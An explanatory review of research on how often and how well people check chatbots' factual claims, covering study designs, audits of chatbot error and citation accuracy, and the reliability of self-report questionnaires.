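# Measuring how people check a chatbot's claims: frequency, methods and accuracy

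## What counts as checking a chatbot's claim

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in fluent prose, often with links to web pages, but some of what they state as fact is wrong. A reader can accept a statement, doubt it or check it. Psychologists and computer scientists study how often people check, how they do it, and how well they then tell true statements from false ones. This research helps show how much harm chatbots' wrong answers do to readers.

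In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge twelve chatbot statements. One was the false claim that George Mallory reached the summit of Mount Everest in 1922 with the help of oxygen tanks, three decades before the official first ascent in 1953. Three hypothetical people read this claim. Ana connects Mallory's name with Everest, finds the claim plausible and accepts it. Ben remembers from school that Hillary and Tenzing got there first, and rejects it. Carla doesn't know, so she opens the link under the statement, reads a page about Everest and then rejects the claim.

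Only Carla has checked the claim. Checking, or verification, means consulting a source other than the chatbot's statement and one's own memory to find out whether the statement is true. The source might be the linked page, a search engine, a second chatbot or a friend who climbs. A check counts even if it leads to the wrong conclusion, so Carla would still have checked if she had misread the page and accepted the claim.

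Lau and colleagues define checking more broadly, and include pausing before endorsing an answer and considering other interpretations. Both happen in the head, so Ben may have done plenty of each without anyone seeing it. The researchers used a narrower definition when scoring their own study. Ten participants had listed things like their own memory as a method of checking, and the researchers did not count those answers. They did count the one participant who had asked a friend.

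Trust is also different from checking, because it is an attitude towards the chatbot. People who trust a chatbot may still open its links out of habit, and people who distrust it may dismiss the answer without looking anything up. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people's existing views of chatbots, including how far they trusted them, influenced the decision to check more than the properties of the answer did. A researcher who used trust as a measure of checking could not have found this. Doubt concerns a single claim and often comes before a check, but Ben doubted the claim and did not check it. Prior knowledge is the hardest of these to keep out of a study, because Ben's right answer and Carla's are scored the same.

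### Frequency, diversity and accuracy

Researchers measure three quantities. Verification frequency is how often a person checks claims, expressed as the number or share of claims checked, or as a rating on a scale. Method diversity is how many kinds of check the person uses. Accuracy is the share of claims the person judges correctly, accepting true ones and rejecting false ones.

A person can score high on one of frequency, method diversity and accuracy and low on the other two, so the three do not measure a single underlying carefulness. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge twelve claims, six true and six false, with the Mallory claim among the false ones. Ben knows a lot of history and gets eleven right without looking anything up, so his accuracy is high but his frequency and diversity are both zero. Carla opens all twelve links but takes any page that loads as confirmation, so she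 accepts every claim. She has checked everything by a single method and got six right, the same score she would have got by accepting everything unread. Ana opens the link for the Mallory claim, runs a web search and asks another chatbot, and so rejects the claim, but she accepts the other eleven at a glance. Her method diversity is the highest of the three, yet she has checked only one claim in twelve and got seven right.

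Real people are rarely this extreme. Still, a study that measures one of the quantities cannot read the other two off it.

A score out of twelve also doesn't show which kind of mistakes a person made. Overreliance is accepting a chatbot's wrong answers, as Ana first did with Mallory, and underreliance is rejecting its right ones. One of Lau and colleagues' true statements is that the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, and a reader who rejects it out of general suspicion is underrelying. Someone who rejects all twelve statements never overrelies but gets the six true ones wrong.

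"Overreliance" and "underreliance" are also used more loosely. Lau and colleagues count reduced checking as part of overreliance, which makes it circular to ask whether people who skip checks overrely more. Yazan and colleagues start from the narrow definitions, but then say that participants underrelied when they checked every answer because they mistakenly believed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. By the narrow definition, those participants underrelied only when they rejected a right answer, not when they spent time checking one and then accepted it.

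### Asking and watching

One way to learn whether someone checked a claim is self-report, which is what people say they did or usually do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered the question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of on-screen signals of how reliable an answer is, people's average rating of how often they double-checked was 3.41, a little above the middle of the scale.

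A behavioural record is a log of what people did, such as the links they clicked or the pages they visited. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded their mouse movements. The hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. Even for ChatGPT, where engagement was highest, the click rate was only about 12%. These figures are compatible with the survey, because a person who opens one link in eight does check "at least some of the time", and twelve students are too few to generalise from. But a reader would get a very different impression of how much people check from the survey than from the behavioural record.

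### Reading the statistics

Lau and colleagues gave 191 people the critical thinking in AI use scale, a 13-item questionnaire that covers verification, motivation to understand AI, and reflection on its wider effects. They then compared people's scores with their accuracy on the twelve claims.

A regression finds the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another, and the regression coefficient, *b*, is the slope of that line. Here *b* was 6.91, so a person who scored one point higher on the questionnaire was, on average, 6.91 percentage points more accurate. Each of the twelve claims accounts for about 8.3 percentage points of accuracy, so the difference is a little less than one extra claim judged correctly. The standard error of 1.92 indicates how much the coefficient might change with a different sample of people. A range of two standard errors on either side of the estimate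 gives plausible values of about 3 to 11 points.

The size of *b* depends on the units, so it can't be used to compare how well the questionnaire predicts accuracy and checking. For people's own ratings of how much they had checked, on a scale from 0 to 4, *b* was 0.28, and for the number of methods they used it was 0.15. A correlation, written *r*, doesn't depend on the units. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Converted to correlations, the three results are about 0.25 for accuracy, 0.15 for frequency and 0.18 for method diversity, all positive but modest.

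R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. With a single predictor, it is the square of *r*. For accuracy it was 0.06, so differences in questionnaire scores were associated with 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. The other 94% presumably came from what people happened to know about Everest and railways, and from lucky guesses. A correlation also doesn't show why two things go together. Careful readers might score well on both the questionnaire and the claims without either one causing the other.

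### How often the claims and citations fail

How much checking matters depends on how often chatbots are wrong, and two audits from 2026 give different error rates. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 6% of answers to general English-language questions about the US elections were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. One chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Both studies count whole answers, so the unit of counting does not explain the gap, but differences in the questions, the chatbots chosen or the strictness of the graders might.

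The grading rule affects the measured error rate. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (October 2025) reported a test by 22 public service media organisations in which 45% of answers contained a significant issue, with sourcing problems in 31% and factual inaccuracies in 20%. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an assessment of several leading chatbots on 22 questions by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, was more favourable. Many answers were reliable and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, though some presented outdated facts as current. These audits don't provide a single error rate, but every one of them found errors. A wrong answer also tends to read as smoothly as a right one, so the name, date and detail about oxygen in the Mallory claim don't show that it is correct.

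A link under a chatbot's claim can help a reader check it only if the link opens. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 links from ten systems, most of them older ones such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open, and 3% to 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and had probably never existed.

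Links from newer models mostly work, and the more common problem now is that the linked page doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined research agents, which search the web at length and write reports with citations. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who stops checking once a page has loaded and looks relevant will miss most of these failures.

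Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, have the same problem, although they are not chatbots in the usual sense. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split overviews for trending searches from March and April 2026 into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims: 4.1% conflicted with the page, and the retrieved text did not address the remaining 7%. Results were much worse for long health questions in September 2026. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Of everything the overviews stated, 20.8% was factual but had no source.

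Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between how well an overview matched its sources and how accurate it was. So if Carla opens the link and finds a page that never mentions Mallory, she has learned that the citation is bad but nothing about Everest, and she needs another source.

The other source is not always better than the chatbot. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reported on a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above the search results did worse. A web search still counts as a check because the definition is based on what the person does, and the accuracy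 score covers the quality of the result.

### Where the measures came from

The idea that verification is something readers do, and that researchers can ask them about, predates chatbots. Lau and colleagues trace their definition partly to 2003 work by Metzger and colleagues, from a time when researchers were studying how people judge the credibility of web pages. The concept of overreliance, or depending on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, comes from research on automated advice. For this concept, Lau and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Lee and See on trust in automation. Experiments on advice also supplied the useful technique of randomly deciding whether the advice is right and then seeing who follows it. Yazan and colleagues took their version of this technique from a 2021 study of medical decision-making by Gaube and colleagues.

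Early chatbot experiments mostly compared a chatbot with a search engine or plain text. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people with a chatbot's help judged claims faster than people reading Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall, but did worse where the chatbot was wrong. Because such experiments gave people one tool or the other, they could not show who would choose to check. Also in 2024, Kim and colleagues let people answering medical questions consult any source they liked, but recorded only their yes-or-no answers about whether they had done so. Recent studies give more detail. Kelley and colleagues found little earlier research on how people check in everyday use, so they asked the general public about it. Lau and colleagues collected a questionnaire score, self-reported checks, a count of methods and an accuracy score from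 the same 191 people. Yazan and colleagues logged the web addresses that 199 people visited while a chatbot gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones.

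## Designing a true-false task around a chatbot

To find out whether checking helps people, a researcher has to choose the claims they will check, decide how many will be false, supply some evidence, write the instructions and set the pay. Each choice can change how often people check and how many answers they get right. Lau and colleagues published the statements, links and instructions from Study 6, the last in their paper, so readers can inspect their choices.

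The researchers recruited 200 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded nine who didn't follow the instructions, left answers incomplete or took an extreme amount of time, leaving 191 people aged 19 to 78. They had calculated in advance that about 159 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22, so the sample was large enough to detect a correlation of that size, but not a much weaker one.

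Participants first filled in the critical thinking questionnaire. Then, in a chatbot window inside the survey, they clicked a button to request each of the twelve statements, which appeared in random order. They marked each one Correct, Incorrect or Unsure, and the chatbot replied with a short acknowledgement that did not reveal whether they were right. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had checked and by what methods, and spent five minutes writing about responsible AI.

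People answered the questionnaire first, so how well they judged the claims could not influence how careful they said they were. But someone who has just agreed that they look at an AI's sources before relying on it may open more links in the next ten minutes than they usually would.

### Choosing the claims

The six true statements are about the Eiffel Tower, the origin of probability theory, the Stockton and Darlington Railway, Tim Berners-Lee's invention of the World Wide Web, honey never spoiling, and sharks being older than trees. Three of the false statements distort facts about famous subjects: Mallory on Everest, the Stanford Prison Experiment, and the burning of the Library of Alexandria. The other three are about a 1991 essay by Evelyn Reed on human evolution, a "Brussels Convention of 1923" on radio bandwidths, and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist called Karen Schreiber.

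Many people can answer several of these from general knowledge. People who follow computing know Berners-Lee's name, and the honey and shark facts circulate as trivia. Lau and colleagues did not measure what participants already knew about the subjects, which they list as one of the study's limitations.

A related problem is that the true statements are mostly familiar and half of the false ones are obscure. Suppose a participant accepts any statement that sounds familiar and rejects the rest. If all six true facts sound familiar and Reed, Schreiber and the Brussels Convention don't, she gets nine out of twelve right without opening a link, even though she accepts the three false statements about famous subjects. Shuffling the order doesn't help, because every participant still sees the same true statements and the same false ones. Researchers could avoid the problem by writing a true and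 a false version of each claim and giving each participant one of them at random. Half would then read that Mallory climbed Everest in 1922, and half that Hillary and Tenzing climbed it in 1953.

The Stanford item has two mistakes. It dates the experiment to 1981 instead of 1971 and describes Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist in charge, as a neutral observer, although he acted as the prison's superintendent. Someone who remembers the year can reject the statement without knowing anything about Zimbardo's conduct. A right answer therefore doesn't show which mistake the participant caught, or whether she would have caught the more important one.

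Some of the true statements also contain more than one claim. According to the Eiffel Tower item, the tower was finished in 1889 and was to be dismantled after 20 years, but its value for radio in the First World War saved it. Twenty years from 1889 is 1909, five years before the war began. A participant who reads closely enough to notice this has reason to doubt the item, but she loses the point if she marks it Incorrect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a study of chatbots that answer questions about ordered records of events, avoided this problem by using ten statements, each with exactly one cited data claim.

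### How many claims are false

Half of Lau and colleagues' statements are false, a much higher share than most users encounter. In ISD's audit of election answers, for instance, 6% were inaccurate. At that rate, a researcher would need about 100 statements to include six false ones, and few participants would sit through that many. An even split gives the researcher equal numbers of chances to see people accept a false claim and reject a true one. But a participant who catches two or three false statements early may start checking the rest, so people probably check more often in such a task than they would with a chatbot that is usually right.

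The first experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* used only correct claims. The researchers wanted to compare claims that came with citations, snippets of computer code, or no explanation. Someone who accepts every claim unread gets a perfect score on a task like this, so it can't show whether people catch errors. The researchers added incorrect statements in a second experiment.

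In *When Should I Trust This?*, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation, with either a correct or an incorrect answer. Participants couldn't grow suspicious over a series of mistakes because they saw only one answer. However, one answer per person isn't enough to measure how often that person checks claims or how accurately they judge them, and a screenshot has no links to open.

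### What evidence the chatbot offers

In the Lau study, a statement could come with no link, a broken link, a working link to an irrelevant page, or a working link to a relevant one. Only the last of these provides usable evidence, meaning a page that opens and bears on the claim. Each participant received the same mix:

| Link with the statement | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
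| Working, relevant page | 3 | 3 |
| Working, irrelevant page | 1 | 1 |
| Broken link | 1 | 1 |
| No link | 1 | 1 |

The true and false statements have the same mix of links, so people can't work out the answers from the links alone. If every true statement had a good link and every false one a broken link, people could get all twelve right by testing the links without reading a page. With the same mix, someone who accepts a statement whenever a page loads, and rejects it otherwise, gets six of the twelve right (four true and two false), the same score as accepting everything. Half the statements have usable evidence and half have none, so the researchers can also compare how the same person does with and without it.

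For each participant, the software randomly assigned a type of link to each statement. Otherwise, an easy statement might always have come with a relevant page and a hard one with a broken link, making it impossible to separate the effect of the link from the difficulty of the statement. With 191 participants, each statement should have appeared with its relevant page for about 95 people and with each of the other three conditions for about 32.

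The design depends on the relevant pages settling the claims, and some do so only indirectly. For the Everest claim, the relevant link leads to a University of Montana column by Rick and Susie Graetz. They write that the 1922 expedition got no higher than 27,297 feet, which refutes the claim, but three sentences later they write that Mallory and his partner "possibly reached the mountaintop" in 1924. A hurried reader who searches the page for Mallory's name could conclude that the chatbot was more or less right.

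The link for the Brussels Convention goes to a page of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). WIPO's *Summary of the Brussels Convention Relating to the Distribution of Programme-Carrying Signals* describes a 1974 treaty that requires countries to stop the unauthorised distribution of satellite signals. It has nothing to do with radio bandwidths in 1923. But cities host many conventions, so the 1974 treaty doesn't rule out an earlier one on another subject.

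The Schreiber item has the same weakness. Its link leads to the Center for Viden om Gigt, a Danish arthritis centre. The University of Southern Denmark's staff page *Karen Schreiber* lists her as associate professor and head of research at a hospital for rheumatic diseases, and the university's conference entry *Pregnancy in RMD's, meet the expert* connects her with the centre. A reader has to infer that no physicist of the same name has won a Nobel Prize. The quickest way to confirm this would be to check a list of Nobel laureates, which means leaving the linked page.

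In the false statement about the Library of Alexandria, Augustus is to blame. The better-known story is about Julius Caesar, and teaching material from the Open University traces it to Plutarch's account of a fire that Caesar started in 48 or 47 BCE. The linked article is from Ohio State University's eHistory site. In Brewminate's republished copy, the writer concludes that nobody can be sure whom to blame. A participant who reads this and chooses Unsure has understood the article, but Lau and colleagues would record the answer as a failure to use the evidence.

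The relevant pages for true statements look like much stronger evidence. They include Britannica's entry on the railway and a short history of the Web from CERN, where Berners-Lee worked. If readers can confirm a true claim as soon as they open a link but have to infer that a false one is wrong, links will help them accept right answers more than reject wrong ones. The researchers could have tested this before the study by showing people each page and asking whether it settled the claim.

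The broken and irrelevant links have flaws too. In Lau and colleagues' list of items, the web address appears in brackets after the statement. The broken address for the shark statement contains the words "sharks are 50 million years older than trees", so a participant who saw it could take the address as confirmation of the claim even though the link didn't open. The broken version of the Everest item also includes an academic-looking reference, "Graetz & Graetz, 2024", which the other versions lack. The irrelevant page for the railway item is the home page of Amtrak, the American rail company. The one for the Library of Alexandria is a list of articles on the same site as the relevant article, so a persistent reader might find the answer in a click or two.

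Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, kept only working links. Their chatbot sometimes produced dead ones, so they regenerated answers until every link opened. They also removed some words and links so that right and wrong answers to a question had a similar structure. Participants could not use a dead link as a warning sign, which probably makes the task more like using current chatbots, whose links mostly open. The Lau task is better for studying what people do when the evidence is missing.

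### The age of the chatbot

The chatbot in the Lau study ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced with far more capable models. The model's age hardly affects the accuracy scores, because the researchers prepared all twelve statements in advance, each in four versions, so GPT-4o's own error rate did not determine which statements were false.

The model's age matters more when applying the results to people who use chatbots now. A current chatbot with web search is much less likely to invent a Nobel laureate, and more likely to cite a page that is on the right topic but doesn't support the specific claim. People who notice an invented laureate may miss a citation like that. The researchers also named ChatGPT-4o in the instructions, so participants' opinions of that product could have influenced how suspicious they were.

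The tools people use to check claims have also improved. A participant who pastes the Schreiber claim into another chatbot today will probably get a better answer than one who did so when GPT-4o was new. If researchers repeated the study with the same twelve statements, people who check with AI tools might score higher than before, even if they checked no more carefully.

### What participants hear beforehand

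Lau and colleagues told participants that the task examined whether people believe AI-generated statements. Most people would take this as a hint that some statements were false. In everyday use, nobody gives such a warning just before the chatbot answers. The researchers also promised that each statement would have a verifiable source, but half the statements had no usable evidence. A participant who clicked on a dead link might have become suspicious of that statement, the chatbot in general or the survey.

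The researchers also told participants twice, with the word "NOT" in capitals, that they did not require other AI tools or search engines, and that they could open the source link if they wished. Some participants may have treated this as a ban, although it wasn't one. For the six statements without usable evidence, those participants could only rely on memory, guess or choose Unsure. The instruction probably reduced both how much people checked and how many methods they used, since a web search and a second chatbot are two of the most obvious methods.

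Lau and colleagues see an advantage in telling participants that they needn't look elsewhere, because those who still do presumably have a strong habit of checking. That is a fair reading of the people who searched, but some of those who didn't would have searched at home and were simply following instructions. The study can't distinguish them from people who seldom check. Giving the instruction to a random half of the participants would have shown how much difference it made.

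Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, encouraged people to check. They put a "Web Search" button below the chatbot, which opened Google's results for the question in a new tab, and let participants use any other source they liked. They also asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited, so participants knew the researchers could see whether they had checked. Because one study provided a search button and the other advised participants that searching was unnecessary, a difference in how often people checked would be weak evidence of a difference between the people themselves.

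Researchers can also choose not to warn participants about possible errors. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people talked to a social chatbot for about 15 minutes, believing the study was about user experience. They learned only afterwards that some of its information might have been wrong. This is closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't combine well with a true-false task, because asking people to mark each statement Correct or Incorrect suggests that some are incorrect.

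### What participants are paid for

Lau and colleagues paid everyone £1.70 for a session of about 17 minutes, or £6 an hour. Participants earned the same whether they checked all twelve statements or none, although checking took longer. The writing exercise took five of the 17 minutes. Even without the questionnaire, that left an average of only a minute to read, check and answer each statement.

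Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus 10p a question. They describe the 10p in one place as payment for each question answered and in another as a reward for accuracy. Only a reward for accuracy gives people a reason to check. Even then the incentive is weak, because participants earn 10p every 29 seconds or so at the hourly rate, and a careful search can take longer than that.

A larger bonus for right answers would probably lead to more checking. The study would then measure how well people can check when they are paid to, which may differ from what they usually do. Outside a study, people check because a mistake could matter. *When Should I Trust This?* varied the stakes by using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine, though no participant's health depended on the medical answer.

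### Questions that chatbots really get wrong

Yazan and colleagues gave each participant six multiple-choice questions, with the chatbot's answer already on the screen. Participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on, and then had to report which option the chatbot had chosen. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. On the question about forest area per person, for example, about half the participants saw the right answer, Suriname, and the others saw French Guiana. Familiarity with a question therefore did not indicate whether the chatbot had answered it correctly. This solves the problem with Lau and colleagues' claims, where the true ones were familiar and the false ones obscure.

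Each question in the Yazan task had four options, so a participant who distrusted the wrong answer, French Guiana, still had to find Suriname among the other three. In a true-false task, a participant who distrusts the Mallory claim can get the point by marking it Incorrect.

The researchers had planned to take all their questions from Search Arena, a collection in which users compare answers from two chatbots with web search. They looked for questions where users had rated both answers as bad, but current models answered most of these correctly when retested. They kept only one question, which asked what global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. No firm had done so, but several had made similar investments in other years or for other amounts, and chatbots tended to name one of those firms.

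Yazan and colleagues also based the other five questions on conflicting sources or easily missed details in the wording. French Guiana has more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a French territory and the question asks for a country. Bottlenose dolphins recognised themselves in a mirror in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites call the elephants the first. Mosquitoes cause more deaths than the Champawat tigress, a tiger that killed people in Nepal and northern India, but they do not eat their victims. The other two questions ask which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil, and when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right.

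These questions are much harder to check than Lau and colleagues' statements. One search can establish who first climbed Everest, but Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries puts Venezuela above Colombia, which the researchers count as the right answer. Someone who reads that page correctly can still be marked wrong. On the internet question, the researchers chose France in 2009 and rejected Estonia in 2000 on the grounds that Estonia's law did not call access a basic human right. They acknowledge that sources disagreed more about this question than about any other. If checking doesn't raise accuracy on questions like these, the reason may be the sources rather than how people used them.

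Yazan and colleagues monitored the answers while they collected data and found no changes, but one answer changed after the experiment ended. By 29 November, Guyana had moved ahead of Suriname in the sources on forest area. The study's results are unaffected, but anyone who reuses the question with the original answer will mark people wrong for finding the current one.

Reusing a set of questions requires checking that the answers and web pages are still current. Answers about past events are less likely to change than answers about rankings, though new research can overturn those too. If a relevant page moves, its link breaks, which changes the experimental condition without anyone noticing. Saving copies of the pages would prevent this. After the study is published, a participant who searches for a statement may find the paper that lists it as false.

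Improvements in chatbots affect the two tasks differently. Lau and colleagues' false statements remain false however good the models become. Yazan and colleagues also set the chatbot's first answers in advance, but participants could then question a live model, GPT-4.1 with web search. If a later study used a better model, the chatbot might correct its first answer as soon as a participant questioned it. That would make the task easier even with the same questions, so a rise in accuracy would not show that people had become better at checking.

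### A checklist for judging a task

- Could participants have known the answers already, and did the researchers measure this?
- Did each claim have a true and a false version, or were the true ones just more familiar?
- Does each statement make a single claim, and do reliable sources agree on the answer?
- Did true and false claims come with equally good evidence, and did chance decide which claims got it?
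- Does the "relevant" page settle the claim, and could the address of a broken link give the answer away?
- What did the researchers say about possible errors and about searching elsewhere?
- Did participants earn more for right answers, and was it enough to cover the time a check takes?
- When did the researchers last confirm the answers and open the links?

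## Asking people how often they check

The easiest way to find out whether participants checked any of the claims they judged is to ask them. Researchers ask in three ways. With a disposition question, they ask what a person is inclined to do, usually by asking whether the person agrees with a statement such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". With a habit question, they ask how often the person checks in daily life. In a task report, the person describes what they did in a task they have just finished.

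The same person can truthfully give three quite different answers, depending on the question. Suppose Ana looks things up at work, where a mistake could embarrass her, but hardly ever at home. She can strongly agree that she tries to check, say that she checks "sometimes", and report that she checked none of twelve statements about Everest and railways, because being wrong about them would have had no consequences.

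Disposition questions are good for ranking people, since the answers sum up many occasions and don't depend on one set of claims, but an answer like "strongly agree" doesn't give the number of checks. Habit questions can estimate how common checking is in a population if respondents understand the words the same way. A task report covers the same few minutes as the researcher's accuracy scores, so it suits a study of whether checking helped, but it reveals little about what people do at home.

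### The critical thinking in AI use scale

The questionnaire by Lau and colleagues measures disposition. People rate each of its 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements concern verification, and they differ in what they ask people to admit or claim:

| Statement | What a person who agrees is claiming |
|---|---|
| "I often look at the sources of AI content before I rely on it" | A frequent habit, though a glance at the name of a website might satisfy it |
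| "I sometimes check other sources or expert opinions to help judge what AI says" | An occasional habit, and the only one that clearly involves a second source |
| "I try to check whether AI content is reliable" | An effort, successful or not |
| "I think it is important to check the accuracy of AI information" | An opinion |
| "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear" | A frequent habit, though rereading for clarity might satisfy it |

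The verification score is the average of the five ratings. The ratings measure agreement with statements that already specify a frequency, so an average of 4 doesn't mean that someone checks four answers in five. Someone who consults a second source twice a year can strongly agree that she "sometimes" does so, while someone who does it every time may hesitate to agree.

The total score is the average of the scores for verification, motivation to understand AI, and reflection. A person who scores 2 on verification and 5 on each of the other two gets a total of 4, the same as a person who scores 4 on all three. Researchers interested in checking should therefore use the verification score, not the total.

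To build the scale, the researchers adapted 90 statements from three older questionnaires on critical thinking, 18 for each of five qualities (verification, scepticism, openness, motivation and reflection). The three senior authors picked 30 of them. Then 24 students and recent graduates in Singapore tried to match each statement to its intended quality. In the first round, 16 of the 30 statements failed. After three rounds of rewriting, three still failed, and the researchers dropped them.

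Next, 270 American adults rated the remaining 27 statements. The researchers used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. They settled on three groups instead of five, cut the list to 13 statements, and confirmed the grouping in two new samples of 376 and 290 people. One of the statements they cut was about checking whether AI information is still up to date, because its ratings didn't fit clearly into one group. That is a good statistical reason, but the cut leaves the scale without a question about outdated answers, which were as common as inaccurate ones in ISD's audit of election answers.

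These steps show that readers recognise what the statements are about and that the five verification statements belong together. None of the steps involved comparing the ratings with what people actually did.

### How consistent and stable the answers are

Internal consistency is the extent to which people's answers to different items agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items that vary about equally, with an average correlation *r̄* between them, it is

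α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

For the five verification items, Lau and colleagues report an alpha of 0.89 in one sample and 0.90 in another. With five items, 0.89 implies an average correlation between items of about 0.62, which is high partly because the items repeat each other. Checking whether content is reliable is almost the same as checking that it is correct, so people who agree with one statement will usually agree with the other.

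All 13 statements are also worded so that agreeing raises the score. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, so their scores will be high and consistent. A few statements worded the other way, such as "I usually use a chatbot's answer without looking any further", would help to identify these people.

The researchers tested stability by giving the scale to the same people twice. Verification scores correlated at 0.75 among 92 university students in Singapore who waited a week, and at 0.66 among 122 young adults, mostly Singaporean, who waited two weeks. The lower figure needn't mean that answers drift over time, because the two groups were different people and the plausible ranges overlap (0.64 to 0.82 and 0.54 to 0.75). Both groups were much younger than the people who later judged the twelve claims, whose average age was 45. Older adults may have more settled habits, or less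 experience with chatbots to base their answers on.

Single statements were less stable than the average of five. After two weeks, the verification statements' stability ranged from 0.38, for sometimes consulting other sources, to 0.54, for trying to check reliability. Many surveys ask only one question about checking. If the errors in people's answers are random, they largely cancel out in a population average, but they weaken correlations. Suppose the disposition to check really correlates at 0.30 with an outcome measured without error. A score with a reliability of 0.66 would correlate with that outcome at about 0.30 × √0.66, or 0.24. A single statement with a reliability of 0.38 would correlate at only 0.18.

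### Why honest-looking scores can still be wrong

People may say they check more often than they do because checking sounds responsible. This is an example of social desirability bias. To test for it, Lau and colleagues gave 290 AI users a true-or-false questionnaire of flattering claims that are unlikely to be true of most people, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Scores on this questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.01 with scores on the critical thinking scale. The researchers conclude that a general tendency to present oneself as thoughtful or cautious probably didn't inflate the critical thinking scores.

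That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people who say they check really do. A correlation depends only on how people differ from one another. If all 290 participants had rated themselves a full point too high, every score would be wrong, but the correlation would still be 0.01.

The exaggeration may also be specific to AI. Ana might admit that she dislikes some people and is a poor listener, but exaggerate how often she checks a chatbot's claims because she has read about chatbots inventing court cases and knows what she is supposed to say. A questionnaire about everyday virtues wouldn't detect her exaggeration. It also wouldn't detect honest mistakes. Someone who rereads each answer and finds it plausible may sincerely believe that he has checked it.

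The correlation of 0.01 with social desirability is for the whole scale, which includes statements about AI's effects on society and the environment. The verification part alone could have a small positive correlation that the other parts offset. Only comparing people's reports with a record of what they did can show how accurate the reports are.

### One answer for twelve claims

After the fact-checking task, Lau and colleagues asked participants which of five options "best describes your behaviour earlier", when they were deciding whether the statements were correct. The researchers coded the answers from 0 to 4. The last column gives one plausible reading of each answer:

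| Code | Statements the participant reports verifying | Possible number out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | A few | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | Some | 3 to 7 |
| 3 | Most | 7 to 11 |
| 4 | All | 12 |

A participant who checked three statements could choose "a few" or "some", and one who checked a single statement has no obvious answer. The steps between answers are also unequal. Going from "most" to "all" might mean checking one more statement or five more. A regression treats every step as the same size, so the slope of 0.28 that the researchers found for this item is a little over a quarter of a step, and nobody can convert it into a number of statements. Asking participants for a number from 0 to 12 would have avoided these problems.

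The question also doesn't define "verify", so participants may have counted checking a statement against their own memory. The researchers could exclude memory when counting methods, but they couldn't exclude it from a rating of "most", because the rating doesn't show which statements a participant had verified from memory.

A single answer about all twelve statements doesn't show which ones a participant checked. Suppose one participant opened the six links that led to relevant pages, and another searched the web for the six statements that had no usable evidence. If both answered "some", the researchers would record a 2 for each. The researchers also couldn't use it to find out whether either participant was more accurate on the statements they had checked.

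The question was well timed, however, because participants answered right after the task, when they could still remember it and it was too late for the question to prompt them to check. But anyone who had read the instructions as a ban on other tools and searched anyway had a reason not to report it, so the reported rates of checking in this study could be too high or too low.

### Why surveys of habit disagree

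Estimates of how many people check in daily life vary widely, in large part because researchers asked and counted differently. Kelley and colleagues found that about 75% of those who answered their question check at least some of the time. In the survey used in F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), 29.9% of users said they regularly check a chatbot's answers. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found that 12 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information (about 19%) had cross-checked it.

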